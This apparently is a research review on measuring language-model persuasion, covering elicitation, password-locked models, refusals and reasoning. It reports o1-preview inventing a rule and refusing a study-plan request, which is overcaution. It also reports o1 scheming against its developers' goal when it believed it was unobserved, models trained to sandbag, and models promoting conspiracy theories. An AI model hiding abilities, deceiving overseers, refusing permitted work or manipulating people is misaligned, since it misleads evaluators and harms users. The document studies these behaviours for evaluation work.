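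Experiments support the idea that eliciting an ability takes little information. *Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to real models, found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable score, and sometimes took only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of the gap, and the pattern extended to reasoning models.

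The difference between inability and underelicitation is a matter of degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a target score. To perform strongly at mathematics, translation and following instructions, a pretrained model could need a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, while less than a kilobyte could be enough after post-training. An ability that is very hard to elicit from a pretrained model can therefore become easy to elicit once the model is post-trained.

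Inability and underelicitation are harder to tell apart in persuasion. Donoway and colleagues separate learning a format, such as starting with "The answer is", from learning the answer itself, and recommend scoring only the answer. A persuasive message has no separate answer to score. If 20 examples teach a model to write shorter and friendlier messages, it has learned a format, but that format may be why people now agree with it.

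The total number of examples is therefore a poor guide. Training probably drew out an existing ability if most of the improvement comes from the first few dozen examples, and is probably teaching a new one if the improvement keeps growing as the examples cover new kinds of argument or audience. The distinction doesn't matter for C(B), which counts any ability the model can gain from training within the user's budget. It matters for forecasting, because someone may later find a simple prompt that brings out a latent ability, but a prompt is unlikely to replace thousands of training examples that teach a new one.

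Tools raise a similar problem. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French. A prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary supplies the ability itself. Now suppose a model can persuade people to switch electricity supplier only when it can search the web for their local prices. A salesperson would use the model with that search tool. A tester could give the same tool to a much weaker model, and if that model does just as well, the tool accounts for most of the result. Either way, the tester should report the score as a result for the model and the tool together.

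### Password-locked models

Nobody knows the highest score an ordinary model could get, so a tester can't tell whether elicitation has reached it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, the capable model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the weak one was Pythia-1B. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. Most of the training prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model wouldn't treat any odd sentence as the right one.

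The researchers then tried to restore the ability without the password and compared the results with the model's score with the password. They did this for programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, a multiple-choice test called MMLU, and a toy task.

On tasks that require long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the letter of a correct answer gives the model far less to learn from than a full solution. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and fine-tuning could even unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden behind different passwords.

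When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, no matter how many demonstrations it was trained on. Testers who fine-tune a model on transcripts from a poor persuader could likewise underestimate how well it can persuade.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. In one method, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and the cycle repeated up to 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in programming and error-spotting, but worked less well in mathematics. Pythia-1B was so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. A model that wins none of its MakeMeSay games would have the same problem, because there would be no wins to reward.

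Such experiments may make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model shortly before locking it, so it was probably easier to elicit than most unused abilities. In the toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The researchers consider their results more informative about intentional sandbagging than about ordinary elicitation failures, such as a badly chosen prompt. An ordinary failure explains a reasoning model's weak persuasion score at least as plausibly as sandbagging does.

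### Later attempts to recover hidden ability

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest based on password-locking. One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, secretly underperformed, and a second team had to find those two. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored both models to full performance on the demonstrated task.

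The training also improved models whose abilities had not been deliberately hidden. One harmless model gained 10 percentage points on a test of graduate-level science questions. Oak gained 35 points on a set of hacking exercises, although giving it the password raised its score by only 13. The training must therefore have done more than remove the lock. Some of these gains may be luck, because the team trained for many rounds and kept the round with the largest improvement. A jump after fine-tuning shows that the first score understated what the model could achieve with that budget, but it doesn't show that the ability had been deliberately hidden.

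The second team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on most tests got worse. The locked models were already attempting the tasks, so the lock had lowered *q* in the formula, and raising *a* could not help.

A November 2026 study by Niyigaba and colleagues complicates the case for fine-tuning. It used two locked Mistral models from an earlier benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 58% on one model and 51% on the other. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few demonstrations averaged only 28% and 18%, and results on the first model varied widely between runs. Their own method, which adjusts a small set of attention heads (the components that pass information between words), reached 52% on both. The test questions were multiple-choice, so the poor result for fine-tuning fits the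 earlier finding that fine-tuning needed hundreds of demonstrations on MMLU.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights. They compared activity when the model answered honestly and when it underperformed, found a direction that separated the two, and set the activity along that direction to its honest value. Across eleven locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction.

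In the one locked model where the researchers tested partial shifts, accuracy stayed low as they moved the activity towards its honest value, then rose sharply about 60% of the way there. A weaker intervention would have produced almost no gain, which a tester could easily have mistaken for inability. The method also needs some examples of honest performance, which may not exist for a model that has never persuaded well.

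Researchers can also train a locked model to resist these methods. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, worked with models that look for security flaws in code. After two steps of fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, an ordinary password-locked model went from finding under 1% of the hard flaws to about 61%. A model trained to resist elicitation stayed below 10%, although its hidden reasoning still often identified the flaw. The same fine-tuning cut the score of the original, unlocked model from about 71% to 24%. Fine-tuning can therefore damage an ability as well as reveal one, so a low score afterwards is weak evidence that the ability was never there.

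These studies show that one method's failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since the method that works best on one lock can do badly on another. They also all used tasks with checkable answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to produce good demonstrations for open-ended tasks, and that fine-tuning on another model's answers could disrupt a reasoning model's own style of reasoning. Both problems affect persuasion tests. A conversation after which someone changed their mind may not be an example of good persuasion, because that person might have changed it anyway.

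### Observations that separate the explanations

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model does well when it attempts the task, and its score rises once it stops refusing | The refused tasks may be easier or harder than the rest |
| Compliance without effort | The work improves when only the stated purpose changes | The new wording may contain a hint |
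| Underelicitation through a poor set-up | Better instructions, more reasoning or more attempts raise the score on fresh tasks | Training may have taught the model something new |
| Sandbagging | The score drops when the model learns that a high score has consequences, though the task stays the same | The model may be reacting to the wording |
| Inability | Several different methods fail, and the same methods succeed on a similar model with a locked ability | The real obstacle may be harder to remove than the lock |
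| A test of something else | The scores do not follow changes of opinion in people who talk with the same models | The study of people may be too small |

Inability is the hardest of the three to show, because the evidence for it consists of failed attempts. The locked model in that row checks the tester's methods. If testers can't recover an ability that the locked model certainly has, their failure with another model is weak evidence of inability. None of the studies above built a locked model for persuasion, but testers could make one by training a good persuader to imitate a poor one unless the prompt contains a password.

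The order of the checks matters as well. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches to elicitation. One is to prompt and scaffold a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the other is to fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. Starting with a helpful-only model helps because refusals can hide the benefit of other improvements. Suppose a model refuses 90% of tasks and a better prompt doubles its success rate on the rest from 30% to 60%. Its overall score rises from 3% to 6%, which looks like chance in a test of 100 conversations. In a version that attempts every task and does equally well on all of them, the same prompt would raise the score from 30% to 60%.

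## Refusal, half-hearted attempts and deliberate underperformance

The clearest case of refusal is the public version of o1, which OpenAI left out of the political comparison because it refused to write the messages. We can't infer from its absence how well it could have written them.

Refusal probably doesn't explain o1's score of 47.1%, because that score belongs to a research version. OpenAI explains in the o3-mini card that it trains research versions to be helpful and not to refuse, even when the answer would be unsafe. The research version of o3-mini lost to GPT-4o too, which also suggests that refusal isn't the cause. OpenAI doesn't say which version of o1 won 53.3% in that card, but it must have been a research version if the public o1 was still refusing.

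OpenAI's reasoning models refuse risky requests more often than GPT-4o, partly because the company trains them to reason through written safety rules before they answer, a method called deliberative alignment. When outside testers sent risky requests to the models, GPT-4o refused 34.2% of them, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%. About 6% of the requests concerned propaganda or misinformation, and about 5% concerned phishing or scams. If a persuasion test used requests like these and counted each refusal as a failure, GPT-4o would score 33% and o1 18%, assuming both succeeded in half of the tasks they attempted.

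The same gap does not appear on harmless requests. Given innocent prompts on safety-related subjects, o1 complied 93% of the time and GPT-4o 91%. So how much refusal lowers a reasoning model's score depends heavily on what it has to argue for.

### Scores before and after safety training

OpenAI published scores for both the research and the released versions of several models. The table includes some tests of other abilities because they help interpret the persuasion results.

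| Test | Model | Research version | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay, conversations with a payment | o1 | 24% | 27% |
| MakeMePay, share of the money taken | o1 | 5% | 4% |
| MakeMePay, conversations with a payment | o3-mini | 79% | lower |
| MakeMeSay, games won | o3-mini | 73% | 62% |
| Biological threat questions, best of five stages | GPT-4.5 | 59% | 0% |
| Software problems in SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4.5 | 35% | 38% |
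| Multi-step computer tasks | GPT-4.5 | 25% | 40% |

The biological questions in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* show the effect of total refusal. The research version scored between 0% and 59% on the five stages of creating a biological threat, while the released version scored 0% on all five because it refused. xAI's reported score of zero for Grok 4.1 in MakeMeSay could also be due to refusal, or the set-up could have failed. A count of refusals would help to distinguish the two.

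In MakeMePay, the released version of o1 received payments slightly more often than the research version, but with 1,000 conversations for each, chance could produce a gap of almost 4 percentage points. The average payment was about $15 for the released version and about $21 for the research version. For the related models o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI found that safety measures significantly reduced both the number of payments and the money taken. OpenAI doesn't say whether those models refused to play the con artist or played the part less well.

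MakeMeSay is a better test of whether a score can fall without refusals. OpenAI says in the deep research card that models do not refuse this game, so it left the research versions out of the chart. The 62% for o3-mini in that card must therefore belong to the released version. The research version had won 73% a month earlier, 11 points more. If OpenAI used ten codewords, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points.

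Safety training may have made o3-mini less inclined to steer a conversation covertly, or changed its style in a way that unintentionally hurt its play. A newer version of GPT-4o might also have been harder to trick. Any of these could lower the score even if o3-mini attempted every game.

OpenAI nevertheless treats the absence of refusals as a sign that it has measured a model's full ability. It wrote that because deep research does not refuse MakeMePay, the released version represents "the maximum capability elicitation". The o3-mini figures are evidence against that reasoning, since they suggest that a model can play every game and still do worse after safety training. But the same effect would explain little of deep research's low score in MakeMeSay. If safety training reduced its wins by the same proportion as it may have reduced o3-mini's, deep research would have won about 28% of its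 games without that training instead of 24%, still far below GPT-4.5's 72%.

A research version also differs from the released model in more than its lack of refusals. The released GPT-4.5 did better than its research version on software problems and much better on multi-step computer tasks. The later training improved the model's performance on these tasks, or at least made its abilities easier to draw out. A tester who wants the highest score should therefore try both versions.

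Both versions' scores may still understate what the model can do. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi argues that o1 scored unreasonably poorly on many of OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities because the company failed to elicit what the model could do. thezvi also objects that OpenAI had largely tested an earlier version of o1, although OpenAI describes that version as nearly final. thezvi criticizes the tests in general and offers no separate evidence about persuasion. But if the criticism is right, poor elicitation lowered both sets of scores, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

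### What models are willing to argue for

Most persuasion tests record only whether the model succeeded. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured whether models try to persuade. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval, developed at the research organisation FAR.AI, defines an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works.

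GPT-4o plays a person who strongly disagrees with a statement and whose starting belief in it is between 0 and 20 out of 100. The tested model is told to persuade this person, and the two talk for three rounds. One grader identifies refusals, and another sorts the remaining messages into persuasion attempts and non-attempts.

The test covers 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as violence and human trafficking. All twelve models tried to persuade on every harmless statement. Only o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to persuade on some statements about controversial issues and about undermining human control. On clearly harmful acts, o3 and o4-mini refused almost every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade in around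 30% of cases, and GPT-4o tried in more than half.

Among OpenAI's models, the two reasoning models refused to argue about some controversial issues and the older chat models did not. A study that compared them on such issues and counted refusals as failures could have found the reasoning models less persuasive just because they refused. But reasoning itself doesn't explain the pattern, since Claude 3.5 Haiku refused although it is not a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is one, usually complied. The companies' choices in safety training fit the results better.

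Refusal is also a poor explanation for weak scores on everyday subjects. A model that readily argues for harmless opinions is unlikely to refuse to reply to a ChangeMyView post about taking shoes off indoors.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics. They also refused 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and undermining human control, where earlier models from these companies had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro made attempts on almost every topic, including the clearly harmful ones, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so only 35% of the time. Rates also rose and fell sharply between successive Gemini Pro releases, so a refusal rate measured on one release may be badly out of date by the next.

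Gemini 3 Pro attempted to persuade on about 90% of the clearly harmful topics at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high setting, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. On sensitive topics, a model like Gemini 3 Pro could therefore score lower on persuasion as reasoning increases, even if the extra reasoning improves the arguments it does write. Testers can check for this by reporting the attempt rate at each setting.

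A more willing model isn't necessarily more effective. In its own tests, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it changed more minds. Kowal and colleagues respond that the estimates were too imprecise to tell whether it did. On average, the odds that a participant's belief changed were about twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were so wide that the difference could have been due to chance.

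### Conspiracy theories and the instruction to stay accurate

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had several leading models argue for or against conspiracy theories with human participants. The models kept their standard safeguards, but the prompts allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Participants who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard arguments against it, and reported more trust in AI.

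GPT-5.2, the exception, almost entirely refused to promote the theories, so its average effect on belief would show almost nothing about its ability to persuade.

The researchers also told models to provide only accurate information, which sharply reduced their success in promoting conspiracy theories. This differs from refusal because a model that follows the instruction can still argue its side, but without the false claims that would have made a false theory sound convincing. A test with this instruction therefore measures how well the model persuades with accurate claims, and a weak result does not rule out strong persuasion with false ones.

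How much persuasiveness a model loses by staying accurate probably depends on the subject. There is usually plenty of true evidence for and against a congestion charge, so a model limited to accurate claims could argue either side well. It would have much less evidence to use when arguing for a conspiracy theory. The large drop in these experiments shouldn't be assumed to apply to ordinary political issues without a separate test.

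The results also depended on the outcome measured. Arguments against a conspiracy theory greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, but arguments for it had little effect on them. Debunking also produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of promotion. Anyone who measured only the posts would have concluded that the models were poor at promoting conspiracy theories, although the same conversations had raised participants' belief in them.

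### Detecting half-hearted attempts

Some replies neither refuse nor persuade. Kowal and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B often responded to harmful topics this way. In one conversation, the model discussed how the police study a crime instead of arguing for the crime. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected reluctance or an inability to make the case. A test with only two categories, refusal and compliance, would have counted the reply as compliance.

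Graders disagree most about refusals and half-hearted attempts. When five different models graded the same GPT-4o conversations on harmful topics, the share they classed as making no attempt to persuade ranged from 7% to 24%. GPT-4o's refusal rate also varied with the model playing the person it was asked to persuade. It was 28% with another copy of GPT-4o and 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers checked their main grader against three people, who labelled a sample of messages as attempts to persuade or not. The sample excluded open refusals, which are easy to spot. The grader matched the majority label 84% of the time. On harmless facts, the three people agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, perhaps because telling a doubter that a statement is true can be seen as either informing or persuading.

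Judging how hard a model tried was much more difficult. The researchers told models to write at a randomly chosen level of persuasive strength, then asked the grader to identify the level. For GPT-4o's messages, accuracy fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% with 100 levels, where guessing would give 1%. The grader chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. An exact match on a 100-level scale is a strict test, and the writer may also have failed to make level 60 any stronger than level 50. Still, a grader may be of little use for measuring how hard a model tried, even if it can reliably tell whether the model tried at all.

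Comparisons by human readers could fill part of this gap. A tester could ask a model to argue for a new bus lane and for a new tax, then have readers compare the messages for detail, directness and concessions to the other side. If the model gives four specific reasons for the bus lane and one vague reason for the tax, it may be holding back on the tax. The tax may also be harder to defend, so the tester should compare both messages with those of a second model that argues freely on both subjects.

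Effort can also fade during a conversation. Kowal and colleagues found that persuasion attempts became less common over ten rounds, as models drifted into side issues or began flattering the other person. Even on harmless facts, the number of messages without an attempt rose from none in the first round to 8 in the second and 37 in the third, though these were few compared with the 2,970 attempts in the same category. Unwillingness is an unlikely cause when the subject is harmless. A model that loses track of its goal needs a different remedy, such as a reminder of the task.

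The reasoning that a model writes before it answers can show that it withheld effort. OpenAI had GPT-4o check o1-preview's reasoning and replies for deception across about 100,000 artificial user requests. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the replies. In about half of those, o1-preview had invented a policy and deliberately left something out to comply with it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked o1 for a study plan to support a university application. The model reasoned that writing one would amount to cheating, and replied only that it couldn't help.

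An application of this kind is persuasive writing, so the example shows how an imagined rule could lower a persuasion score. Such cases make up less than one reply in a thousand, which is too rare to matter much on ordinary requests. They might be more common in a test that asks for manipulation, but OpenAI did not examine such a test in this way. OpenAI also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer.

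### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

To sandbag on a persuasion test, a model has to recognise what the test is for and have some reason to do badly. Apollo Research, which looks for hidden misbehaviour in AI systems, found early evidence that a reasoning model can adapt its behaviour to a test. According to OpenAI's summary in the o1 card, Apollo gave o1 a goal that conflicted with its developers' goal. In 37% of scenarios of one type, o1 pursued the developers' goal when it believed it was being evaluated, and the goal Apollo had given it when it believed it was in real use with little oversight.

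In another task, o1 appeared to process data as requested but secretly altered them to serve its own goal in 19% of cases. GPT-4o never did so. The rate for o1 fell to 6% when Apollo gave it a goal without telling it to pursue that goal strongly. Apollo had designed the scenarios so that scheming was the best strategy. They therefore test whether o1 can scheme, but are a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. None of these results shows o1 hiding an ability to persuade.

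The more recent sandbagging experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues (2026) and Le and colleagues (2026) have the same gap. Both used models that researchers had locked, so they do not show that an unlocked model has deliberately lost a persuasion game.

Deep research's other results make sandbagging an unlikely explanation for its 24% in MakeMeSay. According to OpenAI, the released model solved 47% of professional-level hacking challenges without using the web, and it was the first OpenAI model to receive a medium rating for cybersecurity. It also took more money in MakeMePay than the other models in the comparison. A model trying to look harmless would have had at least as much reason to fail those tests. Difficulty with MakeMeSay is a simpler explanation than sandbagging on that test alone.

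A model's awareness that it is being tested can also change its score, even if it doesn't intend to do badly. It might refuse more often because it expects someone to check its conduct, or comply more often because it assumes that nobody will be harmed. Kowal and colleagues found a possible example of this in persuasion. Their usual prompt described the conversation as a research study and urged the model to try hard. When they removed both statements, the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics fell from almost 100% to 75%. Because they removed the two together, the mention of a study may not have contributed to the drop. The other two models made almost no attempts even with both statements in the prompt.

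A tester could check for sandbagging directly by telling the model, in half its games of MakeMeSay, that frequent wins will lead to restrictions on its use. In the other half, the model would read a notice of similar length about something unimportant. If it won 62% of games with the neutral notice and 40% with the warning, with 320 games in each group, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The tester would still have to repeat the comparison with different wording, because the warning might have distracted the model. OpenAI's descriptions of its four persuasion tests include no such comparison.

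## Whether reasoning makes a model a better or worse persuader

Refusal and sandbagging explain little of deep research's 24% score in MakeMeSay or o1's narrow loss on political messages. These models may simply be poor persuaders, and the way companies train reasoning models gives some reason to expect that.

### How reasoning could help or hurt

Training that mainly rewards correct answers, as R1-Zero's did, doesn't reward a model for finding out what the other person believes, noticing that they are annoyed, or stopping after one good point. Because a mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, the model may learn to start solving immediately and never ask questions. It may also pick up a thorough, heavily qualified style that works in a proof but bores voters. Because all of a model's abilities share the same weights, training that improves one can damage another.

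Reasoning before a reply could also directly make a model less persuasive. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* that questions about other people's minds are only weakly verifiable. A model can check each step of an algebra problem, so further reasoning tends to catch mistakes, but it can't check a guess about what a stranger believes in the same way. Long reasoning may then replace a correct first impression with a wrong one.

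Reasoning could also make a model a better persuader, because a model that thinks first can plan several messages ahead, keep track of what the other side has conceded, and discard a weak draft before anyone sees it.

The effects of reasoning training and of thinking need separate tests. Training changes a model's weights, so its effects remain when the model answers without thinking first. Thinking happens during the conversation, and testers can switch it off in many models. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o mixes both effects with every other difference between the two models.

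### Arguments with thinking switched on and off

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models try to change one another's answers with a single message. On factual questions from MMLU, the persuader argued for a wrong answer after the target model had chosen the correct one. On 1,000 debatable claims, it argued for a different position from the one the target had taken. Three of the models can run with or without thinking. Zhao and colleagues warn that the results may depend on how the prompts were worded, and they describe no separate tuning for thinking persuaders.

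When the target saw only the finished message, thinking made little consistent difference. On the factual questions, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate by 8.7 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by 2.4, but raised Hunyuan-7B's by 1.7. The researchers suspect that thinking can bring conflicting points into the message. That would make sense on factual questions, because a model that works through the problem may find that the answer it has to defend is wrong. This would be less of a problem for a model arguing about a congestion charge.

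Success rose by 21 points on average when the persuader also sent the text of its thinking. To find out why, the researchers replaced that text with other material, usually of the same length.

| What the target saw besides the message | Targets persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
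| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Random tokens produced almost as large a gain as real reasoning, so most of the improvement came from length. The other model's thinking lowered success, which suggests that targets took in some of the content. Random tokens would persuade few people, so these gains reflect how language models behave as targets more than how persuasive reasoning is. They also suggest that a test with simulated targets could overrate a reasoning model just because it writes more.

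Thinking had a more consistent effect on the target. On the factual questions, a target that thought before answering gave in 3.4 points less often when it saw only the persuader's message, and 10.4 points less often when it also saw the persuader's thinking. Asking an ordinary chat model to think step by step also helped it resist, but less. If a company used a reasoning model as its target instead of a chat model, every persuader's score might therefore fall. The targets in this part of the study started with the right answer, so the results do not show whether thinking also makes a model resist good arguments.

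### Negotiation and extraction games

Thinking looks much more useful in negotiation. In *The Price of Thought* (2025), Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues had copies of the same model play three games together in English, German and Italian. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide items such as books and hats, which they value differently, and both score zero if their final proposals conflict. In Clean Up, they rearrange objects on separate grids until the grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, they agree on which items to keep on a sinking balloon without exceeding a weight limit. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games completed within the rules multiplied by the quality of the outcome.

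| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 |

The rows for Qwen and Llama compare separately trained versions, so those differences reflect both training and thinking. For the commercial models, the researchers switched the reasoning mode on and off. They used the same prompt templates in both modes and did not tune the templates for reasoning. In some of the balloon games, they also asked players to write out their strategy before each message, so even the models without thinking did some reasoning.

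Claude 4's results in English suggest that reasoning helped it mainly with calculation. With reasoning, its score rose from 90.1 to 94.4 in Deal or No Deal and from 81.9 to 85.5 in Clean Up, but from 26.2 to 83.8 in the balloon game. That game requires a player to find the most valuable combination of up to 35 items under a weight limit, which is hard to calculate even for someone playing alone. GPT-5, however, improved greatly in Deal or No Deal, from 32.3 to 87.9. But a model can fail that game by breaking a formatting rule, and the combined score does not separate such failures from poor bargaining.

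A high score in these games means that two copies of a model found a deal that suited both. No game rewards a player for gaining at the other's expense, and when thinking was on, it was on for both copies. The results show that thinking helps models reach good agreements, which is part of persuasion in business and politics, but they don't show that a thinking model can persuade someone who has no reason to agree.

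*AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) measures that kind of one-sided gain. In its Adversarial Resource Extraction Game, one model plays a friendly salesperson or fundraiser and has up to ten turns to get money from another model, which has won $100 in a lottery and is supposed to keep it. A third model counts only money that the target hands over unconditionally. Eight models played each other in both roles over 280 games and received separate ratings for persuading and resisting.

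GPT-5.2 was the best at resisting and gave away nothing in 23 of its 35 games as the target. As a persuader it came fifth, 13 rating points behind Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model without reasoning training that came third. Each pair of models met only five times in each role, so a gap that small could easily reverse in another tournament. DeepSeek V3.2 was the best persuader and fifth at resisting.

Sakhawat and Sadab report a rank correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings and conclude that persuading and resisting are distinct abilities. Eight models are too few to support that conclusion, since a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.85. The same data give a correlation of 0.63 when the ratings are used instead of the ranks. The tournament does show that a model can be very hard to exploit and only average at exploiting others.

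The tournament can't show whether reasoning contributed, because the researchers did not vary how much the models reasoned. All persuaders received the same fundraiser prompt, and each turn was limited to 1,024 tokens. If hidden reasoning counted towards that limit, as it does in OpenAI's API, any model that reasoned at length would have had little room left for its message. Longer messages earned slightly less money, which may have been chance, but the tournament gives no sign of the strong preference for length that Zhao and colleagues found.

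### Persuasion that depends on what the target knows and wants

The best evidence for a specific weakness comes from a game called MindGames. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used the game to test whether models can work out what someone believes and wants, and then use that knowledge to change the person's choice. Most tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, only ask the subject to predict what a character in a story will do.

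The target chooses among three proposals, each of which affects three things the target may like, dislike or not care about. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. The persuader cannot lie. Suppose it wants proposal A and the target prefers C. The target likes both faster development and safety, so it would switch to A if it learned that A speeds up development and C reduces safety. But if the persuader tells it everything, the target will prefer B. To win reliably, the persuader has to reveal those two facts and withhold others.

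A simple program plays the target. It answers questions about its knowledge and preferences but offers nothing unprompted, and flattery, emotion and rhetoric don't affect it. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask for this information. In the revealed condition, the control, the persuader sees it on the screen and could win with one message. The persuader has to choose facts strategically in both conditions, so a difference in performance between them should reflect the extra work of finding out what the target knows and prefers.

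The researchers compared OpenAI's o1-preview with 124 people recruited online, over about 200 games in each condition. People won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, but in the hidden games it did no better than chance, which the researchers set at 10%. They report that it trailed people by 11 points in the hidden games, which would put it at about 18%, but the gain they report between the two conditions implies a figure nearer 10%.

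The reasoning models did far better than the chat models when they knew what the target thought, and no worse when they didn't. DeepSeek-R1 won around 70% of the revealed games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. In the hidden games, all of them did about as badly as o1-preview. These results complicate the idea that reasoning models are good at solving problems and bad at dealing with people, which o1-preview's results alone seem to support.

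In the transcripts, o1-preview often told the target too much by arguing before it had asked anything, and then could not win the target back. Its first message gave away 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the target knew and liked in about 40% of games, compared with no more than 23% for the language models.

In the main experiment, people and models received the same instructions. The researchers let the models plan each message in writing but did not otherwise tune the prompt for o1-preview. They then tested variants of the task, with 20 hidden games per variant. A hint that asking about preferences might help made little difference. After reading a transcript of a successful game, o1-preview won 60% of its games. It won 80% when it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. DeepSeek-R1 improved only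 with the forced choice. The chat models asked more questions in every variant but did not win more often.

Much of o1-preview's failure was therefore underelicitation. It could use the answers very well but rarely asked for them. The forced choice gives away part of the solution, because the player learns from it that asking is an option worth considering, and Moore and colleagues regard knowing what to ask as an essential part of theory of mind. But a fraudster could easily put the same advice in a prompt. Even with that advice, the chat models lacked something, perhaps the ability to track so many facts at once.

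A follow-up with OpenAI's later o3 model shows how much the target matters. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with the program as the target, then replaced the program with people. These people pretended to hold preferences the researchers had assigned in one experiment and used their own in another. The model ran with its default settings.

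| Target | Target's knowledge and preferences | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned preferences | revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own preferences | revealed | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 seemed almost unable to persuade unless it was told what the target wanted. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition, though its lead was statistically significant only in the two where preferences were revealed. When assigned preferences were hidden, it still made only 0.4 enquiries per game, but it shared 4.4 facts, more than twice as many as the human persuaders. The same information would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those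 games.

People were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they were more cooperative. They volunteered their preferences, and some may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals seemed equally good. They almost never chose worse than the program would have, so their mistakes do not explain o3's success. In the last experiment, the persuaders could also change what people cared about, which was impossible with the program.

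The samples were small. The 94% comes from 18 games, and in the last experiment the researchers discarded 224 of 422 games because the target's first choice did not match the preferences in their survey answers. They also did not test a chat model with these human targets, so o3's success may not have come from reasoning. Even so, o3 succeeded far less often against the program (6%) than against people (43% to 51%). A company that had tested o3 only on the program could have mistaken a failure to ask questions for an inability to persuade.

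### More thinking and the reading of other minds

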